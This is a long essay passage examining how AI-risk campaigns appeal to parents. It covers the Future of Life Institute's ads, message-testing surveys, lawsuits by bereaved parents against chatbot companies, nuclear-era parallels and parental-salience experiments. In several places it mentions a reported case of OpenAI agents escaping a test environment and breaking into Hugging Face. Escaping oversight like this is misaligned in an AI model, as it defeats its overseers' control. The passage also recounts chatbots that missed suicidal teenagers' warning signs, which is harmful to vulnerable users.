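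Wise has changed her own life less than one might expect. She sends her children to school because they were unhappy at home during the pandemic and she doesn't want to be a crackpot who fails to prepare them for a normal future. She tries to live as if life might be short, with more hugs and trips that sometimes mean missing lessons. She tells the children little about AI. One daughter became interested in extinction after learning about the dinosaurs and used to check the window for asteroids, but the children seem more worried about climate change and pandas, which they have heard more about outside the family. Their fear apparently depends more on how often people mention a danger than on how likely their parents think it is.

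## The "Protect What's Human" advertisements

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute began a television and online campaign in five states, including the one where the mother who took her daughter's photograph to Congress lives. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, organized the 2023 open letter that Yudkowsky thought too weak, and it now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its advertisements also appeal to parents, but they focus on what AI may do to childhood rather than on the fear that children won't survive to adulthood.

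### Growing up with whom

The Protect What's Human campaign could cost up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). It started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with two one-minute advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands". Cardinal & Pine describes scenes of children riding bikes and reading, farmers running their hands over wheat, and parents talking to their children.

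Combs's *Protect what's human* quotes at length an advertisement whose narrator asks whether the next generation of Americans will grow up with the friends, teachers, coaches and "first dates that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator adds that machines cannot raise children and that "we should have a say". The narrator of "Hands" praises the people who built America and says that a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". The advertisement ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

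None of the lines that Hardin, Combs or Cardinal & Pine quote mentions extinction, superintelligence or a child's death. In the first question, the narrator assumes that children will grow up and asks only with whom. This is much easier to answer than the childhood claim, because a mother can see for herself how long her son spends talking to a chatbot and whether he still meets his friends. If she thinks he is fine, she can say so without seeming to risk his life. But a question can't be false, and the narrator doesn't estimate how many children will lose their friends to machines. Almost everyone would agree that machines cannot raise children, and agreeing doesn't commit a viewer to supporting any particular law.

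The Future of Life Institute is more direct about extinction outside the advertisements. Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, told Cardinal & Pine that AI poses risks "to the human race as a whole" and that people had "a matter of a year or two" to bring it under control. The institute's web page *Protect what's human*, which uses the same slogan, lists extinction among the dangers and calls for an end to the development of superhuman AI. In late 2025 the institute also recruited hundreds of well-known people to support a petition to prohibit superintelligence. Its larger aim is public, but a television viewer in Iowa would have to look up the sponsor to learn about it.

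The campaign's language can cover both aims. Aguirre said at the launch that companies were building technology designed "to replace us". A carpenter may take this to mean losing his job, and a parent may think of a chatbot replacing a friend. The institute's web page describes the companies as trying to replace humankind. "Regulate AI" is just as broad, since it could mean age checks on chatbots or a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and a person may want the first without having considered the second.

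### Tests of similar messages

Hardin's announcement reports no tests of the advertisements, and the short description of the campaign on the Future of Life Institute's outreach page doesn't say how many people saw them or whether they changed anyone's mind. But other groups have tested similar messages.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, and people aged 65 or over with adult children were among those who responded most strongly to them.

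This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would persuade people to attend a town meeting. The survey also treated children and extinction as separate themes, so it doesn't show how people would react to a warning that combined them. The childhood claim might be more popular because it mentions children or less popular because it mentions extinction.

A British trial also found extinction to be a weak motivator. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes how Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The entrepreneur expects people to care much more about harm to relationships when the relationship is between a child and a chatbot.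 This is plausible, but the essay supports it with surveys of parents' worries, and worry about jobs didn't fully translate into willingness to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues think stories of teenagers' suicides after talking to chatbots have moved the public because parents can easily imagine losing a child that way. They also cite the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that one boy's death may make people overestimate how common such deaths are, yet they recommend these stories for raising concern, however rare the harm. A campaigner who follows this advice should also tell the audience how common the harm is, if anyone knows. Otherwise the campaign benefits from a mistake its organizers expected people to make.

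In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans and recorded their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) openly describes the plan, which was to start with present problems, including harm to children, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then ask for regulation.

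In the early script, the middle step relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future risks as scaremongering.

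Concern about children alone apparently didn't make catastrophe believable to participants. They needed an example of AI escaping human control, which is much closer to the forecast of extinction. In the first round, they had supported all six proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people about extinction to win support for those rules. However, these findings come from focus groups, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants.

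### Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents

Megan Garcia, a lawyer and mother of three, endorsed the campaign at its launch. Her eldest child, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024, at 14. Project Syndicate's *AI Will Supercharge Surveillance Capitalism* recounts that she had noticed him withdraw and leave the basketball team, and had limited his screen time and taken his phone away. She had never heard of Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, until police searched his phone after his death. He had been in a romantic exchange with one of its chatbots. Garcia says that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gave no warning and didn't refer him to anyone who could help.

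Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in the first wrongful-death case against an AI company. She also joined a movement for online safety that had begun with social media. Kang's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* describes a video call on which Garcia told her story to other bereaved parents, most of whom blamed social media for their children's deaths. One was Julianna Arnold, whose 17-year-old daughter died after a man she had met on Instagram gave her fentanyl. Arnold, who leads a group called Parents Rise, said they knew then that "AI was our issue, too". Parents who blame AI and parents who blame social media now go to congressional hearings and state legislatures together.

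They have had some success. In April 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to check users' ages and would ban minors from companion chatbots (Nhando, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, 2026). Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats. It declared bankruptcy in October, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In late November, *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argued for a general legal duty for such companies to take care of their users, which was still only a proposal.

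The bereaved parents have influence because few things anger the public as quickly as harm to children, especially when a large company seems to have caused it for profit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) points out that safety researchers had concentrated on dangers such as biological attacks, while language models' first harms to society included teenagers' suicides.

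In the campaign's launch statement, Garcia said that AI had entered children's lives "often without parents even realizing it", and evidence from outside her family supports this. Torney told senators on behalf of Common Sense Media that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Garcia also called for bringing the technology "back under human control before it's too late". She was talking about chatbots that prey on children, but someone who fears superintelligence could have used the same words.

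### What a parent can prove

Garcia can name a child who died and show what he and the chatbot wrote to each other. A lawsuit can produce more evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath. In a case that Nhando describes, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted them. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services more than a hundred times. Both figures may be correct, in which case OpenAI's systems detected the danger and the dispute is over whether the company responded well enough.

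It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused a death. A teenager who takes his own life may have been unhappy for several reasons, and a chat log can't show what he would have done without the chatbot. Garcia settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided the question in her case. The settlement doesn't establish whether the company was responsible.

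Molly Russell, a British girl, died after Instagram had shown her harmful material. After hearing evidence, a coroner concluded that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. This official finding concerns one child and doesn't establish how often such deaths happen.

Researchers can't estimate the danger to an average child from individual lawsuits, however many there are, because lawsuits leave out the teenagers who use chatbots without coming to harm. They need to compare large numbers of young people over time. They can also test the products directly, as Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford did by posing as teenagers on the leading platforms. Such tests can reveal dangerous replies before another child dies.

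A parent who fears extinction can describe her fear, explain the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous, and cite estimates like Hubinger's. She can also point to the break-in at Hugging Face, though it supports only the part of the forecast about AI escaping control. Because extinction hasn't happened, she can't name a child who died in it or produce records of the event or the company that caused it.

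Still, she shouldn't have to point to a victim. If the forecast is right, there will be no victims until the catastrophe and nobody to sue afterwards, so the lack of victims today is no evidence that her child is safe. Listeners therefore have to judge her warning by the forecast alone, and the bereaved parents' cases do little to support it. If the parents' allegations are true, companies released products without protecting vulnerable users, which is a reason to distrust those companies with more powerful systems. But a chatbot can harm a lonely teenager without being anywhere near able to overpower humanity.

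### The case for a broad movement

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by an entrepreneur, argues that campaigners should begin with the harms that move people to act. Its main precedent is the campaign by Molly Russell's father, which began with what Instagram had shown his daughter and helped lead to Britain's Online Safety Act, a much broader law. Parliament later rejected calls to repeal the law, and ministers have extended it to AI chatbots. The essay suggests that a law about children and chatbots could grow in the same way, but admits that this is the least proven part of its argument.

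The essay also compares PauseAI's biggest march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is weaker because signing a petition is far easier than travelling to London for a march, and because a town can block a building but has no power to stop superintelligence.

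Supporters of a broad movement can also argue that coalitions are a normal part of politics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with uniting many groups by connecting immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Trade unions and churches may back the same bill for different reasons without anyone thinking that either has cheated the other. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the London march a great success because half of the marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with present harms. The marcher who complained that a host kept mentioning threats to children evidently disagreed.

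Some bereaved parents have joined knowingly. Parents Rise is one of the organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI, another group that campaigns about extinction. Arnold has spent years in politics and can easily find out what these groups want, so it would be patronizing to assume that they have fooled her. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, but they can want companies held accountable without sharing those fears.

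In March 2026 the institute also announced a partnership with Florida to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI. This work would make sense even if nobody feared extinction, which makes it harder to argue that the institute raises children's present troubles only to draw people into worrying about extinction.

### The case against starting with nearer harms

A PauseAI organizer who had spent about a year with the group once agreed with the broad approach but gave it up. They had expected recruits to eventually take the risk of extinction seriously, like people who become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral argument. But when the people running a Facebook group of 80,000 opponents of AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The organizer now thinks extinction should be at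 the centre of everything PauseAI does. When the group protested against Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, for example, protesters used signs and speeches to explain that the broken promises mattered because of the risk of extinction.

These failures involved artists and copyright, so they can't show that a campaign about children would fail too. The organizer also objected that a movement that attracted people for other reasons would have been "pointed in the wrong direction". This objection is more serious, because it would apply even if recruitment went well. If 50,000 parents joined because of chatbots and Congress then passed the GUARD Act, most of them could reasonably leave the movement satisfied, even though companies would still be free to build superintelligence.

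The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wants AI to advance quickly, objects from the opposite side. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He is more worried about organizations that survey the public to find messages that will turn it against AI, including messages about children. Ng has an interest in the outcome, since he supports a White House proposal to stop states from limiting AI development, and he doesn't accuse the institute by name. But he usefully suggests checking whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whatever will sway people at the time.

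The institute passes part of that check, because it has warned about the largest dangers for years and says so on its website. Testing messages isn't wrong in itself. A doctor may try several explanations of a risk to find one that patients understand. Testing becomes a problem when the message that tests best misleads people about what they are supporting.

### Which rules serve both aims

The overlap between the two causes depends on the rule being proposed. Banning minors from companion chatbots might have protected Garcia's son but wouldn't slow the development of superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would leave the chatbot he used on the market. Trippenbach and colleagues see more overlap in testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. In comments to Cardinal & Pine, Aguirre made a similar case by comparing AI with medicines, which companies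 must test before selling.

Even a testing law would help with both dangers only if Congress wrote it to cover both. Checking whether a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts is very different from checking whether a system can escape human control. A rule that applied only to products on sale would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they escaped during a test. Companies will also try to narrow such laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their main products from states' rules. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that a campaign about nearer harms could produce only age limits or parental controls.

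In its 2025 session, California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. This shows that legislators can deal with both issues, but not that concern about chatbots helped to pass the law on catastrophic risks.

### Telling parents what they are joining

A parent who supports a chatbot law because of an advertisement loses nothing if that law passes. Scelfo, who would rather address present harms first, could support it too. The objection becomes stronger if the institute later cites that parent's support as a mandate to prohibit superintelligence, since she may oppose that ban.

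Campaigners can avoid this by being open about their reasons. In an online debate about PauseAI, a critic worried that mass movements lose sight of their goals, citing environmentalists who opposed nuclear power. A supporter answered that leaders could stay honest by saying they personally care most about extinction but want to work with artists who have lost income. Similarly, Ekō's petition *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) accuses companies of addicting children and says that AI should not "wipe us out", so a parent who reads it before signing can see that the campaign is about both.

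The institute could add a sentence to its advertisements: "We also want to ban superintelligence, because we think it could kill everyone." Messages about extinction do badly in tests, so the institute would probably lose some support. But the viewers it lost would include those who had never agreed with that aim.

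## Baby teeth, the Daisy advertisement and The Day After

Opponents of nuclear testing used children's teeth in their campaign more than sixty years before Yudkowsky wrote about Nina's. They wanted the teeth because a laboratory could measure the radioactive material in them. Two later appeals, the 1964 Daisy television advertisement and the 1983 television film The Day After, are closer to the warnings about AI because they showed children in a nuclear war that hadn't happened.

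### From a bomb test to a tooth

A nuclear explosion above ground throws radioactive material into the stratosphere, and rain and snow slowly bring it down. One of the most hazardous products is strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's leaflet for parents, *Baby Tooth Survey*, explained how it reaches children. Plants take up strontium from the soil, cows eat the plants, and the strontium passes into their milk along with the calcium. Children who drink the milk build both into their bones and teeth.

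Teeth are better than bones for measuring past strontium intake. Rosenthal explains in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that bone keeps renewing itself, while the crown of a tooth stays as it was when it formed. About a third of the crown of a baby incisor forms before birth and the rest soon afterwards. An incisor that falls out at six therefore shows how much strontium the mother and then the baby took in about six years earlier, and researchers can collect it without hurting anyone.

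The biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed a worldwide census of baby teeth in August 1958. The Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and other citizens in St. Louis had founded that spring, began collecting teeth in December. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, people there were already alarmed by a government report suggesting their region was a "hot spot" for radioactivity. The physician Louise Reiss directed the survey, and women volunteers catalogued the teeth. Children heard about the survey on children's television programmes and received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science".

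In the spring of 1960, the volunteers collected 10,000 teeth in one month. Reiss published the first results the next year in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, using 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. Washington University in St. Louis, whose dental school did the measuring, puts the total by 1970 at almost 300,000, while the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health puts it at more than 320,000.

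Rosenthal, who ran the laboratory, gives these averages for the incisors of St. Louis children, in picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. One picocurie is about two atomic decays per minute.

| Born | Strontium-90 in incisors |
|---|---|
| 1952–54 | 0.45 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

The strontium level in incisors was about 0.63 times the level in the milk on sale when the teeth formed, whether fallout was rising or falling. Children in California had roughly half as much strontium in their teeth as children in St. Louis, while German children born in 1952–54 had about as much as those in St. Louis.

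Popular accounts tend to give the increase as a multiple, and the multiples vary. Harvard reports more than thirty times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1958 as in those of children born in 1947. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* gives fifty times for 1963 against 1950. These multiples are so large partly because the starting level was close to zero, and a parent can't tell from them whether the final amount is dangerous.

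The baby teeth proved that bomb tests had put radioactive material into children who had no say, but not how many of them, if any, would fall ill. The survey did not follow the children's health, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out. A decade after the first results, Rosenthal still described the biological effects of such levels of radioactive material as unknown.

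### "We plead for our children's lives"

The best-known campaigners to use this evidence were Women Strike for Peace, a network that began with a one-day strike on 1 November 1961. The Soviet Union and the United States had just resumed nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years. Robinson (2021), in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, repeats the usual estimate that 50,000 women in 60 cities took part, but notes that Amy Swerdlow, a member who became the group's historian, could not verify it.

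The women picketed, lobbied and told people to boycott fresh milk, under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison". In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which looked for communists in American organizations, summoned fourteen of their leaders. Supporters brought children and handed the witnesses roses. Blanche Posner, the first witness, told the congressmen that when mothers put breakfast on the table, they saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 as well as Wheaties and milk.

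They chose this image carefully. Boulton, in an article on the group's press coverage, cites Swerdlow's account of members who tried hard to look ladylike and ordinary. They wore hats and gloves, and in interviews they claimed to know little about politics, although many had links to existing peace groups. Newspapers that usually mocked protesters treated them kindly. This technique, much like choosing which mother to send to Congress, gave readers a somewhat false idea of who the women were. But nobody had to trust them about the strontium, because the laboratory's measurements didn't depend on who was campaigning.

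Some of their placards went beyond the survey's findings. Boulton quotes one that read "we plead for our children's lives", which implies deaths, but the survey had found only exposure. Kennedy (1960), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils*, was more exact. He said that fallout so far was no serious threat to the existence of mankind, but that no dose was harmless. He added that the children with cancer might be too few for statistics to detect, yet they mattered greatly "in human and moral terms". A listener could accept the moral point without believing that her own son was likely to get cancer.

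The campaigners also gave frightened mothers something they could do. They recommended powdered milk instead of fresh, which made sense for iodine-131 because it loses half its radioactivity in about eight days and so decays while the powder is stored. Strontium-90 takes 28 years to lose half, so storage does almost nothing. The campaigners' main demand was also simple, since governments could prevent most new fallout by ending open-air bomb tests.

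### How much the teeth had to do with the treaty

On 25 July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Harvard credits the tooth survey with "a vital role" in Kennedy's decision to sign. The Missouri Encyclopedia agrees that the findings led to significant changes in policy, and says St. Louis activists played an important part in pressing the government to stop testing above ground. It adds that the treaty passed swiftly after the survey announced a thirty-fold rise since 1951, but the timing doesn't show that the announcement caused the treaty to pass.

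The fifty-fold rise, the most dramatic figure, can't have influenced the treaty, because it was found in the teeth of children born in 1963, who hadn't grown them by the time the treaty was signed. The Week mentions the rise as if it were among the survey findings that Reiss's husband presented to a Senate committee two months before the signing. According to Rytomaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, the first analyses covered children born between 1949 and 1957.

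Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, credited Women Strike for Peace, the peace group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, rather than arms controllers inside the government, with persuading Kennedy. Robinson, who has worked with Women Strike for Peace, cites this with some pride. Wiesner was well placed to know, though he was talking about public pressure in general.

There are other explanations for the test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* cites both the outcry over fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which left both superpowers eager to ease tension. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that leaving out underground tests broke the deadlock, because only a ban on those tests would have required inspectors on Soviet soil. Burr and Montford (2003) add that pressure on both sides to continue testing also shaped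 the treaty. The treaty's terms don't settle the question, since a ban that allows underground tests would be expected from leaders worried about fallout and also from leaders who couldn't agree on inspections.

The day after the agreement, Kennedy gave four reasons for it in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). Reducing fallout came second, after easing tension with the Soviet Union and before preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race. He granted that the number of sick children might seem "statistically small", but objected that the tests polluted everyone's air without their consent. He had made much the same argument in Wisconsin in April 1960, before Reiss published any results from the tooth survey, so he didn't get it from there. The survey probably helped make the public care about fallout, which made a treaty easier to defend,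 but nobody has shown how much difference it made.

### The girl with the daisy

On 7 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign paid NBC to broadcast a sixty-second advertisement. A three-year-old girl stands in a field, pulling petals off a daisy and miscounting them. When she reaches nine, a man's voice starts a countdown from ten. She looks up, the camera closes in on her eye, and at zero a nuclear explosion fills the screen. Johnson says that people must love each other or die. A narrator then asks viewers to vote for him, because "the stakes are too high for you to stay home."

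Nobody in the advertisement mentions Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent. Viewers could supply the name themselves, since Goldwater had voted against the test ban treaty and had talked about using low-yield nuclear weapons in Vietnam. A voter could reasonably worry about that record. But to connect it to the girl's death, the voter would have to believe that Goldwater would make nuclear war much more likely, and the advertisement contains no argument for that. Goldwater could not easily reply, because the advertisement contained no statement about him that he could correct, and complaining would confirm that everybody had thought of him.

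Johnson's campaign also ran a version of the argument without the child. In "Confessions of a Republican", from the same agency, a man in his late twenties talks to the camera for more than four minutes. He names Goldwater, complains about Goldwater's contradictory positions and support from the Ku Klux Klan, and says he is afraid Goldwater's approach might lead to nuclear war. Far fewer people remember this advertisement than "Daisy", but it is much fairer, because a Goldwater supporter could look up the positions and argue back.

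The campaign paid to show "Daisy" only once, but television news programmes repeated it, so many people saw it as a news story. There is little evidence for the claim, made in some accounts, that it was one of the most important causes of Johnson's landslide. Johnson was already about 30 points ahead in national polls that summer, and in November he won by about 23. His lead might have shrunk more without the advertisement, but this can't be tested against similar voters who hadn't heard of it, because it reached the whole country at once.

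### One hundred million viewers

Harris and Raskin wanted an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. About 100 million Americans watched it, several hundred times the number who saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. In the film, tension between NATO and the Warsaw Pact over Germany turns into a nuclear war, which destroys Kansas City and leaves the people of nearby Lawrence, Kansas, to die slowly of burns and radiation. A farmer's young son looks towards an explosion and goes blind.

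The film-makers had good evidence for what happens to the boy. Doctors had treated survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments had set off hundreds of bombs and measured the results. The film's closing text warns that a real attack would probably be worse. The film-makers had much less evidence for the part of the story in which the war begins. Nobody knew how likely that was, and the film gives no estimate. The makers of *The AI Doc* lacked evidence both for how a catastrophe would begin and for what it would do to people, which is partly why Kwan found no single worst case to film.

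Researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast, expecting a large shift in opinion because both supporters and opponents of nuclear disarmament had predicted one. They mostly found small effects. People thought and worried more about nuclear war, at least for a time, but their views on weapons and defence policy barely changed. The surveys were imperfect because viewers chose to watch, and so differed from those who didn't, and because weeks of publicity had reached nearly everybody before the first round of questions. Even so, if the film had greatly changed public opinion on nuclear weapons, the results should have shown it more clearly.

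One explanation is that most viewers already thought a nuclear war would be dreadful, and people who share that dread can still disagree about how to prevent one. Ronald Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David in October. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed", and concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. A supporter of disarmament could have felt the same way and concluded that the missiles should be scrapped. Fear of extinction from AI can likewise lead to opposite conclusions, since one frightened parent may want a worldwide halt while another wants her own country to reach superintelligence first.

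### Children who did grow up

Monique Corzilius, the girl in the Daisy advertisement, is now 65. Millions of children who practised hiding under their desks also grew up, including the writer in The American Conservative who had doubted he would reach ten. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should believe the same warning from people worried about AI.

The sceptic's argument works well against forecasts that nuclear war was close and nearly certain, but badly against forecasts of a serious danger that was more likely than not to pass. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each year of the Cold War, which is about the yearly risk that Hubinger's estimate implies for AI, the chance of getting through the 42 years from 1949 to 1991 without one would have been about 66%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 96%. Someone who thought these two yearly risks equally likely in 1949 should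 therefore have lowered the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 41% by 1991. But at 10% a year, the chance of getting through would have been about 1%, so survival is good evidence against a forecast that high.

Monique Corzilius's survival is even weaker evidence about whether the warning in her advertisement was right, because Johnson's campaign was warning about what could happen if he lost, and he won. Yudkowsky's forecast is also conditional, so it would not be proved wrong if governments banned superintelligence tomorrow and Nina grew up.

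Near misses are better evidence of how dangerous a situation is than the fact that people survived it. In 1963 Kennedy told Americans that three times in two and a half years he had had to report that the country was on the verge of direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union, over Laos, Berlin and Cuba.

Any list of past extinction warnings will contain only ones that did not come true, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived to list one that did. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should allow for this. The problem is smaller for nuclear war than for superintelligence. Kennedy estimated that a full nuclear exchange would kill more than 300 million people, which would have left most of the world's population alive to confirm the warnings.

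A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk averaged about 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964, after the two largest testers had stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, and had fallen to about 9 by 1967. Anyone whose prediction hasn't come true can use this excuse, so a person who does should be able to point to something that changed, as Rosenthal could with the strontium-90 levels in milk.

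It is still fair to ask about past warnings. The American Conservative's writer also brings up nuclear winter and climate change. As he remembers it, the warning twenty years ago was that climate change would wipe everyone out in ten years, and the warning ten years ago was that it would do so in twenty. Lumping these warnings together isn't a good test, because they came from different people with different evidence, and the climate scientists he has in mind mostly weren't predicting human extinction within a decade. A better test is to check how one person's dated forecasts, or forecasts made by one method, turned out. The writer accepts that the past failures don't entitle him to dismiss the warnings about AI, and he asks the scientists to be much more specific about what they fear.

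Specific warnings are easier to prove wrong. No outcome could disprove "Children alive today may never grow up", because "may" allows for every child growing up. The father who said that his four-year-old wouldn't live to start secondary school gave a date, so if she starts, his neighbours can ask him what he got wrong and give less weight to the next date he offers. Hubinger would have much less to explain if a baby born today reached eighteen, because if he is right and the yearly risk stays the same, the baby has about an 83% chance of doing so. Even then, people in 2044 will probably be able to count his warning among those that failed.

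## What experiments show about thoughts of children and adult judgment

Psychologists bring children to mind for some people, chosen at random, and not for others, then ask everybody the same questions. Parental salience is the state of having one's role as a parent, or children in general, brought to mind. This method allows, on a small scale, the kind of comparison nobody could make between voters who saw the Daisy advertisement and similar voters who had never heard of it. Most of the experiments concern everyday dangers, charities or moral rules rather than AI, so they bear on the childhood claim only indirectly.

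### Caution and suspicion

In *The vigilant parent*, Eibach and Mock (2011) reasoned that parents come to associate their role with watching for danger. They ran two studies with parents and non-parents, bringing the parental role to mind for only some participants. Parents who had the role in mind perceived greater risk and made more cautious choices in the first study, and trusted strangers less in the second.

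Both groups of parents judged the same dangers, so their average estimates can't both have been right. But the result doesn't show which group was wrong. A reminder may make a mother exaggerate dangers, or it may make her notice some she had been ignoring. The cautious choices are even harder to call a mistake, because someone with a child to support has a good reason not to gamble.

Distrust of strangers could make a parent more or less likely to support a worldwide halt to AI development. She may be less willing to believe a company that promises to be careful. But a halt would depend on foreign governments keeping their word, or on inspectors catching them if they didn't, and she may trust both less too.

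Gilead and Liberman argued that people care for children in order to protect close kin, so the same motive might make them aggressive towards outsiders who seem threatening. In *We Take Care of Our Own* (2014), they report three studies with 866 participants in total. Their methods included showing parents pictures of babies or asking them to recall the first week after their own baby was born. Such prompts increased bias against an out-group when its members posed a salient threat. *Brief Exposure to Infants Activates Social and Intergroup Vigilance* suggests that the presence of infants makes people warier even without an obvious threat.

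If this effect is real, campaigners for a treaty who mention listeners' children and then China's progress in AI may make those listeners more eager to beat China than to negotiate with it.

### Reminders that did little

Other researchers have found it hard to produce such effects reliably. *Does Caring Breed Contempt?* (Hofer, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 34 parents and 19 non-parents judged odd but apparently harmless acts, such as a woman having horns permanently fixed to her skull. Some answered "Are you a parent?" before judging and others afterwards. Parents who answered it first were harsher about the odd acts but no harsher about shoplifting. Kerry and Murray later tried the same reminder on 350 American parents. It had no effect on how harshly they judged disloyalty, disobedience and impurity, and PsyPost reports that it didn't make them more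 socially conservative.

*Experimental and cross-cultural evidence that parenthood and parental care motives increase social conservatism* (Kerry, Al-Shawaf and colleagues, 2022) used a stronger method. In the first experiment, described by Taylor (2022) in *Having children, not growing old, makes you more right-wing*, 376 American students, almost none of them parents, looked at pictures of either cute children or leisure pursuits. They then imagined related activities, such as choosing names for a baby, and answered questions on subjects such as marriage and abortion. A second experiment had 1,924 participants. In both, social conservatism increased among people who engaged strongly with the task about children.

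That condition weakens the finding, because the researchers could randomly assign who saw the children but could not control who became absorbed in them. In their survey of 2,610 adults in ten countries, people with a stronger wish to care for children were more socially conservative, whether or not they were parents. The students who enjoyed imagining a baby may therefore have been more conservative before the experiment. In the group's largest study, of more than 426,000 people in 88 countries, parenthood accounted for most of the tendency of older people to be more conservative. But that result can't show how briefly thinking about children affects anyone, and people's views on marriage are a poor guide to their views on superintelligence.

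Hofer and colleagues ran seven experiments and one observational study with 1,790 people in total, using some of Gilead and Liberman's methods. In one experiment, participants looked at either kittens and puppies or furniture, all in need of a home. In the others, they wrote about a time they had looked after a baby or young child, or about something else, and in two of these they also talked about it for three minutes. All participants then rated how wrong various acts were, such as a chef not washing his hands after using the toilet.

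Across the seven experiments, thoughts of caring made judgments of potentially harmful acts harsher by 0.06 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.17, so the effect may be zero and is unlikely to be large. In the six experiments that covered harmless acts, judgments of those acts were 0.04 of a standard deviation less harsh. Women in Vancouver who had a young child with them didn't judge significantly more harshly than women who were alone. People who generally felt more tender and protective towards children did judge harmful acts more severely, but some other difference between people could explain this.

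These studies didn't repeat the tests of risk, trust or hostility, so they don't overturn those findings. But they make it less plausible that any passing thought of a child greatly changes adult judgment. Hofer and colleagues call their results inconclusive, partly because nearly all the participants in six of the experiments were students without children, and because writing a paragraph may not make anyone think like a parent for long. A father who hears that his daughter will be dead before secondary school is reminded of children far more strongly than a student who writes about babysitting.

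### Generosity

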